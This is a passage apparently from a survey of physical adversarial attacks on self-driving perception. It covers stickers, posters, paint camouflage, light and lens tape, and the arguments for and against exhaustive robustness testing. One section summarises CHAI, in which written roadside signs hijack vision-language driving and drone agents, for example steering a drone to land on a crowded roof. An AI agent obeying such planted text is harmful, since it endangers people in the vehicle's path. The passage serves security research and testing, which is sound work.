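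EOT and RP2 provided some evidence that the answer is yes, but only for classifiers. A classifier only has to name a sign that fills most of the image, whereas a detector first has to find the sign in the whole scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (October 2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos. Both detected every altered sign in the published pictures, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones.

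Lu and colleagues attributed this to the hand cropping. If someone crops the sign neatly and rescales it to a standard size, the classifier receives much the same image from 5 m as from 20 m, apart from lost detail, so the claim that the stickers survive changes of distance goes largely untested. A detector's boxes sit slightly off the sign, so the pattern's position within the box varies, and the detector also uses the surroundings. The classifiers' input was also only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have left fewer pixels for an attacker to change. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

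Two months later, three of the four sceptics fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a pattern over frames from several videos of a camera approaching stop signs, much as EOT averages over conditions. They printed three versions and filmed them from a car. Faster R-CNN detected the two milder versions with little trouble. It detected the third, which had a far more extreme pattern, in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a real sign nearby. The altered signs were 30 inches across and the ordinary ones 20, which probably made the attack harder. However, the team suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped to hide the extreme sign in one video. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

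Stronger attacks on detectors followed in 2018. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN, which proposes many overlapping regions and classifies each one. The detector can find a sign if it classifies even one of these regions correctly, so the attack averaged the error over all of them, as well as over random backgrounds, positions and sizes. It changed only the red part of the sign and left the white letters readable. In indoor photographs taken at 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, the detector labelled one of the altered signs a person 87% of the time.

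Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended RP2 to YOLO v2. This detector divides the scene into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, 1,805 boxes in all. To hide the sign, the attacker has to push the stop-sign probability below the threshold in every one of them, so the team minimised the largest. They also varied the sign's position, size and perspective during the optimisation, because a sign crosses from one grid cell to another as the camera moves. The results are shares of video frames in which the detector failed to find the sign:

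| Attack | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers on part of the sign | YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| The same poster, as a transfer attack | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Attacks optimised for one image rarely survive a change of viewpoint, and fooling a classifier is not the same as fooling a detector. A pattern also needs to be large and obvious to work across many conditions. The sceptics were right about all of this, but they were wrong to treat the weakness of existing patterns as a reason not to worry. A majority vote over frames protects the car only if most frames are correct. With YOLO v2, the vote would miss the sign even outdoors. When the poster was transferred to Faster R-CNN, nearly 60% of outdoor frames were correct, so a vote over the whole video would still find the sign.

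Neither side had shown that a car would fail to stop. The attacks on YOLO v2 worked up to about 30 feet (9 m), and Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to future work. A car at 30 mph has to start braking about 15 m before the stop line. If the detector finds the sign at 20 m and loses it at 9 m, the loss may come too late to matter, depending on how long the tracker retains the sign. At 20 mph the braking distance is only about 7 m, so an attack with a 9 m range matters much more.

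*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a different objection, that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. This is persuasive for a single junction, although human drivers can still see a stop sign under stickers and so have less reason to report it than one covered by a bag. The objection is also weaker against attacks that hide a vehicle or make one appear, because a car can't treat every empty stretch of road as if something might be standing there.

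### Posters, paint and stripes

Researchers have since altered much more than signs. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025; AAAI 2026) describes AdvRoad, an appearing attack, in which a poster on the road surface makes a detector report an object where there is none. The target is a 3D detector, which uses camera images to locate objects in three-dimensional space. An earlier attack, AdvPoster, used a conspicuous pattern. AdvRoad instead trains a network to generate many different posters, all with the texture of a road.

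AdvRoad first generates road-like posters, then adapts them to the scene. On the most lenient of four measures of attack strength, the first stage alone scored 23.4, the second alone scored 26.7, and the two together scored 62.6. On the strictest measure, the two together scored 23.3. The variety of posters also makes defence harder. A developer can add a known poster to the training images and train the detector for two more rounds. This works well against AdvPoster because each training run of the attack produces only one design, but a new AdvRoad poster may not resemble the ones the detector has learned to ignore.

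A flat poster looks different from each direction, and a small patch on a car's door disappears from view when the car turns. Painting the whole vehicle avoids this. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes such an attack. The attack targets systems that combine images from six cameras into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of numbers describing the surroundings as if from above. Other parts of the software then use this map to find vehicles or plan a route.

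The attack targets the map rather than any one detector. Working in the CARLA simulator, the team rendered a car with a candidate paint pattern in all six camera views and computed the map. They then computed the map for the same scene without the car and subtracted one from the other. The largest differences clustered around the car's true position. The software adjusted the paint to reduce the differences within 15 m and 15 degrees of that position, so that the map with the car resembled the map without it. A separate network added shadows and other environmental effects to the rendered car. The optimisation used 2,500 simulated samples and took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

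For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed it with a multi-camera rig. They collected 150 samples from different directions and distances, and another 150 of the car in normal paint. They measured the success rate as the share of vehicles detected in normal paint that the model no longer detected in camouflage. It averaged 51.18% against models whose inner workings the attack had not used.

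That is a substantial result for a full-size vehicle, but the black-box tests were fairly favourable to the attacker. The 3D detection models tested as black boxes were other configurations of BEVFormer, the same family as the model the team used to design the paint. The attacker also assumes that the target builds a bird's-eye-view map. In simulation, the camouflage beat earlier designs by an average of 36.2% for object detection, although Lyu and colleagues did not re-optimise those designs for the new setting.

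Small patches have improved too. Zhu and colleagues optimised a single patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, hoping that whatever fooled both would also fool a third detector. In digital tests on a standard photograph collection, the average detection score (mean average precision) over three detectors was 28.32 with the patch and 54.24 with a plain grey one. Any patch can cause misses by covering part of the object, so the gap of about 26 points measures the effect of the pattern. For the real world, the paper includes pictures of successful attacks with printed patches and claims consistently high success, but gives no rates.

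Depth perception offers another target. A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions, finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted. With focal length $F$ in pixels and distance $B$ between the lenses, a shift of $q$ pixels corresponds to a distance of

$$Z=\frac{F\,B}{q}.$$

Suppose $F$ is 1,000 pixels and $B$ is half a metre. A wall 20 m away then shifts by 25 pixels between the two images. If the wall has identical vertical stripes every 20 cm, they appear 10 pixels apart, and the software can match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. The measured shift then becomes 15 or 35 pixels, which gives an estimated distance of about 33 m or 14 m. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida published an attack on stereo depth that uses stripes. An attacker using a repeated pattern like this one needs no access to a neural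 network, because the ambiguity comes from the geometry.

### Light, and changes to the sensor

Some attacks alter the viewing conditions or the camera instead of the object. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations, which use light. The attacker then controls part of $v$ in the formula. The light leaves no trace on the object once it is off, but daylight reduces its contrast, so these attacks should be easier at night.

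Other attackers change $c$. The survey also covers stickers on the camera and a translucent patch, which its designers tried on a production Tesla Model X. In work presented in 2026 at VehicleSec, a meeting on vehicle security, researchers put tape on the sensor. Such a change has fewer conditions to survive than a sticker on a sign. A mark on the lens stays in the same part of every frame and does not shrink with distance, though its effect still depends on the light and on where the sign appears in the image. But the attacker has to reach the vehicle, and the tape affects only that vehicle.

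### Written commands

The newest kind of physical change works differently, through the meaning of written words. Some driving agents and drones now use a large vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Such a model can read a sign held up beside the road and may treat the words as an instruction.

*CHAI* (2025), short for "command hijacking", turns this into an attack. In one scenario, a drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof to make the model identify that roof as the safe place to land. In another, police use a drone with tracking software called CloudTrack to look for a missing patrol car. The self-driving system it attacks is DriveLM, an agent that answers a series of questions about the road scene and derives the vehicle's next action from the answers.

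An attacker could simply write a command on a board, but CHAI also searches for effective wording and, in most of the applications, for the colours of the letters and background. The letters alone can take about 16.8 million colours. The tests cover both scenes used in the search and new ones. This distinction matters, as in EOT, because the attacker cannot know in advance exactly which image the model will receive.

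Words have an advantage over the patterns produced by EOT and RP2. People designed writing to be legible from different distances and angles and in different light, so a sign with large letters already survives many of the conditions that destroy a fine pattern. The sign is also fully visible to people, and a board telling vehicles to drive on at a crossing would look odd, but a passer-by might take it for a prank or a badly worded notice.

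The attack succeeded in 81.8% of trials against DriveLM in simulation. The physical trials used printed signs, real light and a real camera, but they were run on a small robot car, not a full-size vehicle in traffic.

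## The argument that physical attacks cannot be tested exhaustively

By 2026, researchers had attacked driving software with stickers, posters, paint, light and written commands. To test a car exhaustively against physical attacks, a tester would have to show that

$$f(c(a(s),v)) = y \quad\text{for every } a\in A \text{ and every } v\in Q.$$

As before, $s$ is the scene, $a$ an alteration to it, $v$ the viewing conditions, $c$ the process that forms the image, $f$ the network and $y$ the correct output. $A$ is the set of all alterations open to the attacker, and $Q$ is the set of all viewing conditions a car might meet. The argument that nobody can run such a test has four premises:

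1. An exhaustive test needs a described set, and nobody has a complete description of what an attacker may do to physical objects.
2. The result for one perturbation varies with the viewing conditions, so the cases multiply.
3. Physical trials are slow, costly and only roughly repeatable.
4. A pass in one condition does not guarantee a pass in a nearby one.

Some of these premises matter more than others. The number of cases and the cost of trials are obstacles only to testing every member of the set, which is also infeasible for digital perturbations. A proof about the whole set needs no trials, but it needs a description of $A$ and a formula for $c$.

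### Nobody has a complete list of physical changes

The digital set $B_\epsilon(x)$ can be defined in one line, but nobody has written such a definition for $A$. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* concludes that an attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign can make "essentially any modification to the sign or the surrounding area".

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how attackers change an image. Defenders submit image classifiers that answer "bird" or "bicycle" or decline to answer. Attackers receive the complete model and may submit any image. An attack succeeds if human judges agree unanimously that the image shows one of the two and the model confidently answers with the other. A single success defeats the model. To stop defenders from declining everything,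 the rules require correct answers on 80% of a set of ordinary images.

When there is a limit on how far an altered image can differ from the original, every permitted image has the same correct label as the original. Without that limit, people have to judge each image separately, so no program can decide which answers are errors. A model also can't pass permanently. The first model to withstand 90 days of attacks wins half the contest's prize money, but this proves only that nobody found an error in those 90 days. Brown and colleagues also warn that a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. For example, a model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the image slightly.

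The premise should be corrected slightly to say that nobody has a description of the alterations together with the right answer for each one. A tester could include every attack on a camera without listing alterations, because each attack has to reach the network as an image, and the set of all images the camera could record can be described exactly. But most of these images show nothing recognisable, and somebody would have to decide whether each of the others contains a stop sign.

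New kinds of attack also keep appearing. The 2025 version of the survey by Wei and colleagues lists sticker attacks on traffic signs published in 2018, projected light in 2021, shadows in 2022, reflected light in 2023 and infrared laser reflections in 2024. A test plan that covered every listed method published by 2020 would have missed the last four. Chi and colleagues sort attacks into eight forms and eleven target tasks, compared with five and six in an earlier survey, though some of the increase comes from finer sorting.

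*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack in which fluorescent material is applied to the sign and the attacker shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes patches whose effect depends on a separate trigger or on coloured light. In one demonstration, the patch had no effect on a model's distance estimates until someone projected light onto it. Red light increased the estimated distance to the object by more than 20%, and green light reduced it. A tester who examined this patch only in ordinary light would not have detected the attack.

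### How the cases multiply

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how much the success of a fixed pattern depends on camera position. They printed patches, attached them to seven objects, including three road signs, and photographed them from many positions. The table gives the share of photographs for which an image classifier chose the attacker's label.

| Distance from the object | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
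|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 m to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | not listed |

Few of these positions have a rate close to the overall 45.26%. The figures are evidence that position matters, but they are not an estimate of the risk on a road, because most of the distances are much shorter than those at which a car has to recognise a sign.

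Light also matters, but not for every attack. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested a printed patch meant to suppress all detections in a scene, using a fixed group of household objects indoors. Dimming the room made little difference, but the patch stopped working when the image became so bright that parts of it turned pure white. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) projected patches onto a car and found no statistically significant effect of ambient light (p ≈ 0.332). That does not prove the effect is zero, and *SlowPerception* (2024) lists ambient brightness as a constraint for another projector-based attack. A tester can therefore ignore some conditions for some attacks, but has to find out which ones for each attack.

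An illustrative count shows how quickly the cases add up. Suppose a tester chooses five sign types, ten patterns, five approach paths, four light levels, three kinds of weather, three speeds and three print qualities. That gives

$$5\times10\times5\times4\times3\times3\times3 = 27{,}000$$

cases. With three runs per case and five minutes per run, the programme takes 6,750 hours, or more than three years of eight-hour working days, not counting the time spent waiting for rain.

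The count also covers only one version of the car's software. In simulated driving scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that two detectors responded differently to the same changes of view, and they point out that similar results from one position are weak evidence about results from the others. After a major software update, the tester might have to start again.

### What a physical trial costs

A large manufacturer could afford the 6,750 hours needed to test 27,000 cases. Ten cars on a test track would finish in about four months, so cost alone doesn't make this impossible. Cost does keep the number of cases small, though, and published research has tested far fewer than 27,000.

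*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers often have to build the software, sensors and vehicle themselves, which makes their results hard for others to reproduce. *SlowPerception* cites cost and safety as reasons for not testing its attack on a complete self-driving vehicle. *AD²* (2026) explains that it uses simulation because covering many scenarios with a real vehicle would be expensive and demanding.

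Tests without a vehicle are easier to repeat. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, with people wearing patches 24 cm square. At 20 trials per case, the 27,000 cases would take 45,000 hours.

A second run also does not exactly repeat the first, because the sun has moved, the car takes a slightly different line and the camera adjusts its exposure. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which tested printed patches on cut-out figures of people, calls the performance of physical attacks "erratic" and suggests that ambient light and losses in the camera are among the causes. Each "case" in the count therefore covers a small range of conditions, and the same case can pass on one run and fail on the next.

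Laboratories cannot divide the work and add up their trials into one large test, because they measure success differently. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that some papers count any misclassification as a success, while others require the attack to evade a popular defence.

### Why a pass does not cover its neighbours

A finite number of trials could cover a continuous range of conditions if results changed slowly enough. Let $m(v)$ be the amount by which the detector's score for a sign exceeds the threshold. Suppose we knew a number $K$ such that

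$$|m(v)-m(v')| \le K\,|v-v'|$$

for any two conditions $v$ and $v'$. A pass with margin $m$ would then guarantee a pass at every condition closer than $m/K$.

Suppose a car approaches a sign from 25 m to 5 m, and the margin is 0.3 wherever the tester measures it. If $K$ is 0.1 per metre, each measurement covers 3 m in either direction, so four measurements cover the whole approach. If $K$ is 3 per metre, each covers only 10 cm in either direction, and the approach needs about 100. Testing every combination of 100 distances, 100 angles and 100 light levels would take a million measurements. If $K$ is unknown, no number of measurements can establish that the whole approach is covered.

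Software can calculate a limit $K$ on how fast a network's output changes as the pixels change, although $K$ is often too large to be useful. A physical test also needs a limit on how fast the pixels change as the car moves and the light shifts. That limit depends on $c$, and some changes are abrupt, such as a branch moving in front of the sign.

In Yuan and Zhang's table, the patches almost never worked at angles above 45° from less than 1 m away, but they worked in two thirds of the images taken at those angles from 1 m to 3 m. Someone who had tested steep angles only at close range would have judged the patches harmless at those angles. The figures combine seven objects, so part of the difference may come from which objects the team photographed from each position.

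Lu and colleagues object that an altered sign works only from a few distances. This makes the attack less dangerous, but it also makes a tester who samples a few distances more likely to miss it.

### The number of cases is not the difference

The least realistic number in the count of 27,000 is the ten patterns. An attacker who divides a sign into a grid of 20 by 20 squares and paints each in one of eight colours can choose from

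$$8^{400} \approx 10^{361}$$

patterns. Nobody could print them all, let alone drive past them.

Verifiers have produced proofs that cover digital sets of about $10^{3780}$ images, so the size of this number alone does not make exhaustive testing impossible.

The difference has three other causes. The digital set can be described exactly and the correct label for every member is known, but neither is true of the physical set. A digital trial takes a fraction of a second, while a physical trial in the example takes five minutes. Finally, a verifier starts from the pixels, so it doesn't need a formula for how they were produced, whereas a proof about a painted sign needs a formula that relates the paint to the pixels in every kind of light and weather.

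The grid fully defines its $10^{361}$ patterns, so a verifier could in principle cover them all if a simple formula mapped them into the image. Proofs about patches take a similar approach by treating the patch as a block of altered pixels. The argument is therefore strong against the claim that somebody has tested a car against all physical attacks, but much weaker against a claim about one specified kind of attack.

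### Limits on the attacker

One objection is that attackers have much less freedom than the argument assumes. Their patterns have to work after printing and from a distance, and probably shouldn't alarm passers-by.

Many colours cannot be printed, but this hardly seems to make attacks less effective. Yuan and Zhang varied how strongly the attack software favoured printable colours, from not at all to five times their usual setting, and the patches worked over almost the same range of distances and angles. In the grid example, cutting eight colours to black and white still leaves about $10^{120}$ patterns.

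Distance is a more serious restriction, because fine detail blurs and only coarse patterns remain visible. A grid of 5 by 5 squares in eight colours allows about $4\times10^{22}$ patterns. That is far fewer than $10^{361}$, but a computer checking a billion patterns a second would still need more than a million years. A grid of 3 by 3 squares in black and white allows only 512 patterns, and a tester could print them all. But at low speeds the last few metres decide whether the car stops in time, so an attack doesn't have to work from far away.

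Whether an alteration must look innocuous depends on the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* distinguishes attackers whose changes must be undetectable from those who only need to avoid suspicion and those with no such constraint. The paper found no convincing example of a real system where an attacker would need an undetectable change. A subtle alteration may stay in place longer and is easier to deny, but an attacker who fails with a subtle pattern can try a conspicuous one. A tester who limits $A$ to innocuous changes makes the set smaller, but no formula defines "looks innocuous", so human judges must decide what belongs to it, as in Brown and colleagues' contest.

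These limits mainly weaken the premise that the cases multiply, because they rule out most patterns. They have little effect on the premise about the missing description, because they apply only to printed patterns, not to shadows, lasers or future kinds of attack.

### Grouping similar conditions

To test a bridge, engineers group similar loads and test the worst of each group instead of every possible arrangement of cars. A tester of driving software could do the same with light, weather and speed.

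If preliminary trials showed that speed and light level made no difference to a particular attack, the 27,000 cases in the illustrative count would shrink to 2,250, and the programme would take about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. Some evidence supports this kind of reduction. In Yuan and Zhang's simulated scenes, rolling the camera about its viewing direction had less effect than most other movements. *The Fluorescent Veil* reports that angle mattered little except at the extremes tested, 60° to one side and 30° to the other.

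But a group is useful only if its members behave alike, and the members of the obvious groups often don't. In Yuan and Zhang's experiment, the patches worked in 48.96% of images at distances of 1 m to 3 m and angles of 15° to 45°, so a tester could have learned almost nothing about one photograph in that group from the result of another. The right groups can also differ between attacks. Schack and colleagues found that their patch still worked when tilted up to about 40° up, down or sideways, but lost its effect when rotated more than 20° in its own plane. That rotation would make no difference to a round pattern of concentric rings.

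Grouping test conditions lowers the total cost and reduces the number of cases, perhaps by a factor of ten or more for a known attack, which considerably weakens the premise about multiplying cases. It doesn't remove the premise about neighbouring conditions, because a tester who checks only one condition in a group is assuming that the others behave the same way. For an attack that nobody has tried yet, there are no preliminary trials to justify the groups.

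### Rebuilding the scene in software

The most promising reply is to supply the missing formula for $c$ with a differentiable renderer, which is software that draws a scene and calculates how each pixel would change if an object, a colour or the camera changed slightly. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) used this approach early on to search for harmful patterns on a simulated road surface. *MetAdv* (2025) draws the altered objects with a differentiable renderer and the background with the CARLA simulator. It can also send commands to real vehicles.

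Rendering makes each trial much faster. At 22 frames per case, as in the stop-sign approach described earlier, a computer handling 30 frames a second would finish all 27,000 cases in five and a half hours, and it could repeat each one exactly.

The results are useful only if the rendered images affect the network as real ones do. Yuan and Zhang tested this by rebuilding each scene from ordinary photographs as a 3D Gaussian splat, a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software can draw from new positions. They added the patch to the rebuilt object and rendered the scene from the positions where they had photographed the printed patch. The attack succeeded in 45.96% of rendered images and 45.26% of real ones, which they report as 99.30% consistency.

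That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an overall average. A cruder method that pasted a flat patch into each image reached 93.54% on the same measure, even though it predicted 59.85% success at close range and steep angles, where the real rate was 0.19%. The splat method was right about those positions, but beyond 3 m it overestimated the attack's success, predicting 42.17% at angles under 15° where the printed patches achieved 24.70%. Yuan and Zhang therefore limited their main conclusions to shorter distances, but cars need to detect signs from much farther away.

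Colour and light are harder to reproduce than shape. When Schack and colleagues changed the colour of the room's lighting, their detector had a mean average precision of 0.4. They then trained a small network to find the digital colour change that best matched the real one, but the detector scored only 0.14 on the matched image, so the digital version made the patch seem much more harmful than it was. Yuan and Zhang's tests leave out changes in light and weather, and *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) adds that nobody can fully simulate the noise and physical wear of real sensors. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), two standard detectors performed so poorly on CARLA's images that the researchers retrained them before testing any attacks, which means that a tester who does this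 is testing a different network from the one in the car.

Even with a perfect renderer, testers could not try every case. Yuan and Zhang varied nine properties of the camera and its position one at a time, with 91 values for each property. They made three slightly varied images for each value, which gave 2,457 images per scene. Varying all nine properties together would have meant testing about $4\times10^{17}$ combinations.

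A formula also makes proofs possible, and these could cover the gaps between trials. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) describes how to calculate bounds on every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions in a Gaussian-splat scene, which a verifier can then use as its input set. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) works with homographies, the formulas that relate two views of a flat surface such as a sign. It derives an exact formula for the pixel values from the camera's position and uses it to bound how much they can change as the camera moves, which is the missing part of $K$ for this one condition. The paper describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem and existing methods as covering only a narrow part of what can change as an image forms.

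Rendering removes much of the premise that trials are slow and costly, at least for attacks that the software reproduces faithfully. It also weakens the premise about neighbouring conditions, though so far mainly for camera position and much less for light, weather and printing. Any proof applies only to the rebuilt scene, so its value on the road depends on how closely that scene matches the real one. Rendering does not affect the premise about the missing description, because somebody still has to choose which alterations to render. In 2018, even a tester with a perfect renderer would have had little reason to include infrared laser reflections.

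## What a sample of tests can and cannot show

When testers cannot check every case, they test a sample to estimate how often the system fails. Suppose a car approaches the same doctored stop sign several times and stops every time. This limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but doesn't prove that the car never fails.

### The bound from failure-free runs

Let $p$ be the chance that the car fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the limit, testers look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

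$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Three clean runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than 63%. A car that failed on 63% of its runs would still complete three clean ones about one time in twenty, and a worse car would do so less often. Twenty clean runs lower the limit to 14%, and 300 lower it to 1%. For a large number of clean runs $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$.

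The formula applies only to independent trials, and frames from one approach are not independent. Fourteen clean approaches of 22 frames each produce 308 clean frames. Someone who treated each frame as a trial would claim a failure rate below 1%, but the upper limit on the share of approaches that fail is 19%.

### Why 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used this formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile is a trial, the failure rate to rule out is $1.09\times10^{-8}$, and solving for $n$ gives

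$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting a limit on it, requires data on about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe outcomes are easier to test because they are more common. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under four million injury-free miles would be enough to set a limit on the injury rate.

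The cars would also change during such a long test. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VP-AutoTest* that manufacturers keep updating their driving software over the air, so after 12 years most of the miles would have been driven with versions no longer in use.

### An attacker chooses after the test

The bound holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the tested ones. This is a reasonable approximation for rain, glare and careless drivers if the test fleet drives where customers will, but not for attacks. The 275 million miles might not include a single doctored sign, and an attacker can wait for the test to end and then pick a case it missed.

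Suppose there are two cars and 1,000 possible sticker designs. Car A always fails on one design and never fails otherwise. Car B fails on 2% of runs whatever the design, perhaps because of glare. A tester picks a design at random for each of 300 runs.

| | Failure rate averaged over designs | Failure rate with the worst design | Chance of 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.1% | 100% | 74% |
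| Car B | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

Average-case robustness is how well a system performs over a given mix of cases, and worst-case robustness is how well it performs on the most damaging case in the set. Car A is better on average but much worse in the worst case. It will probably pass the test, and the testers will be right to conclude that its average failure rate is below 1%. But an attacker who owns a copy of the car's software can try all 1,000 designs at home and print the one that works.

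Averages per mile hide this problem. If someone puts that design on a single sign, every Car A that passes will miss it, while the fleet's overall failure rate may hardly change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, similarly criticizes net failure rates for leaving out "risk hot-spots".

Sampling still has a use, because the attacker chooses the alteration $a$ but has little control over the viewing conditions $v$. The quantity that matters is

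$$\max_{a\in A}\;\Pr_{v\sim V}\big[f(c(a(s),v))\neq y\big],$$

the failure rate of the most damaging alteration over the conditions $V$ that cars will meet. For a fixed alteration, repeated runs can estimate the probability, and the zero-failure bound applies. They can't find the maximum, which requires a search over alterations. Even the conditions are partly the attacker's choice, since someone can pick a junction that faces the setting sun.

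### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

A directed search uses the result of each test to choose the next. Suppose a car fails only when the sun is between 10 and 11 degrees above the horizon, out of a range from 0 to 90. A tester who picks heights at random would need about 270 runs for a 95% chance of hitting that band. If the detector's score falls steadily as the sun approaches the band from either side, a tester can follow the falling score and reach the failure in about a dozen runs. If the score stays level until the sun enters the band, earlier results don't show where to test next, and the search does no better than random testing.

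*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on how to find dangerous driving scenarios. A search typically starts with a scenario whose values, such as the speed of a car ahead or the angle of the sun, can each vary within a permitted range. Zhang and colleagues explain that harm usually requires both a condition that triggers an error, such as glare, and a situation in which the error is dangerous, such as a short gap to the next car. If glare hides the car ahead for one frame, the tracker will very likely make up for the missed detection. A search that counts only missed detections will therefore collect many harmless ones.

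Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, searches for a whole sequence of disturbances. At each moment of a simulated run, the search program chooses a disturbance $d_t$, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's next step. Over many runs it learns to maximise

$$\sum_t \log P(d_t)\quad\text{among sequences that end in a failure,}$$

where $P(d_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance in normal operation. The result is, ideally, the most likely way for the system to fail. This suits accidents better than attacks. A particular arrangement of stickers has practically no chance of arising naturally, so the method would rank it last, although an attacker could print it in minutes. To look for attacks, the tester has to replace the probability with a limit on what the attacker can do.

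Computing power limits how much any such search can cover. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* describes a 2019 search that ran up to 16 copies of the CARLA simulator at once on eight graphics processors, with different maps, weather and road shapes. A typical run lasted 60 to 100 frames at ten frames a second. If every copy kept pace with real time and restarted instantly, they could complete at least 5,760 runs an hour. That is plenty for searching over a few adjustable values, but it would cover only a negligible fraction of the $10^{361}$ sticker patterns counted earlier, so a search over patterns has to use the network's own calculations to decide what to try next.

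### A billboard designed to turn the steering

In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) carried out such a search with a real object on a real road. They looked for a single printed picture that would disturb the steering in every frame as the car drove past. They attacked a version of NVIDIA's DAVE network, which takes one camera image and outputs a steering angle.

The team placed a billboard measuring 6 by 4 feet beside a straight campus road. They covered it in a plain colour with contrasting corners, so that software could locate it in each frame and measure how the light altered its colour. They then filmed it from a car at 10 mph, along three slightly different lines, from about 100 feet away until the car had passed. With these videos, the software repeated four steps:

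1. Calculate which points on the billboard have the most influence on the steering angle in each of a batch of frames.
2. Keep only a fixed number of points per frame, so that changes meant for one frame interfere less with those for another.
3. Adjust the new colours for the light and for what a printer can reproduce.
4. Insert the altered billboard into the frames and add up the steering errors. Keep the alteration if the total has grown, and occasionally even if it hasn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

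The researchers printed the result, pasted it on the billboard and drove past at 20 mph. They counted a frame as a failure if the steering error exceeded 19.8 degrees, because at that speed such an error would take the car a metre off course in a third of a second. They designed some billboards to steer the car left and others right.

| Light | Intended direction | Average error predicted from the videos | Average error measured on the road | Frames over the limit |
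|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.37° | 26% |

Of the 900 frames, 268 exceeded the limit. The 900 frames cover only six combinations of light and direction, so they are much weaker evidence about other roads than 900 separate drives would be. They do prove that a printed billboard can cause large steering errors in this network. Random testing would almost certainly never have found such a picture.

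In all six cases, the measured error was between 32% and 77% of the predicted value. Even the closest match fell short by nearly a quarter, so Zhou and colleagues understate the gap when they write that the measured error was in many cases only slightly smaller. These predictions came from videos of the same billboard on the same road, so a prediction from a fully simulated street could easily be further off.

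A person drove the car, and the researchers calculated afterwards how the network would have steered. If the network had been steering, an error in one frame would have changed the view in the next. The researchers tried to allow for this by including videos of abnormal driving in the search. They also defined a set of all the frames that any passing car might record, but conceded that it may be impossible to construct.

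### Benchmarks with simulated and rendered patches

A benchmark gives every team the same scenes, so that others can compare their results.

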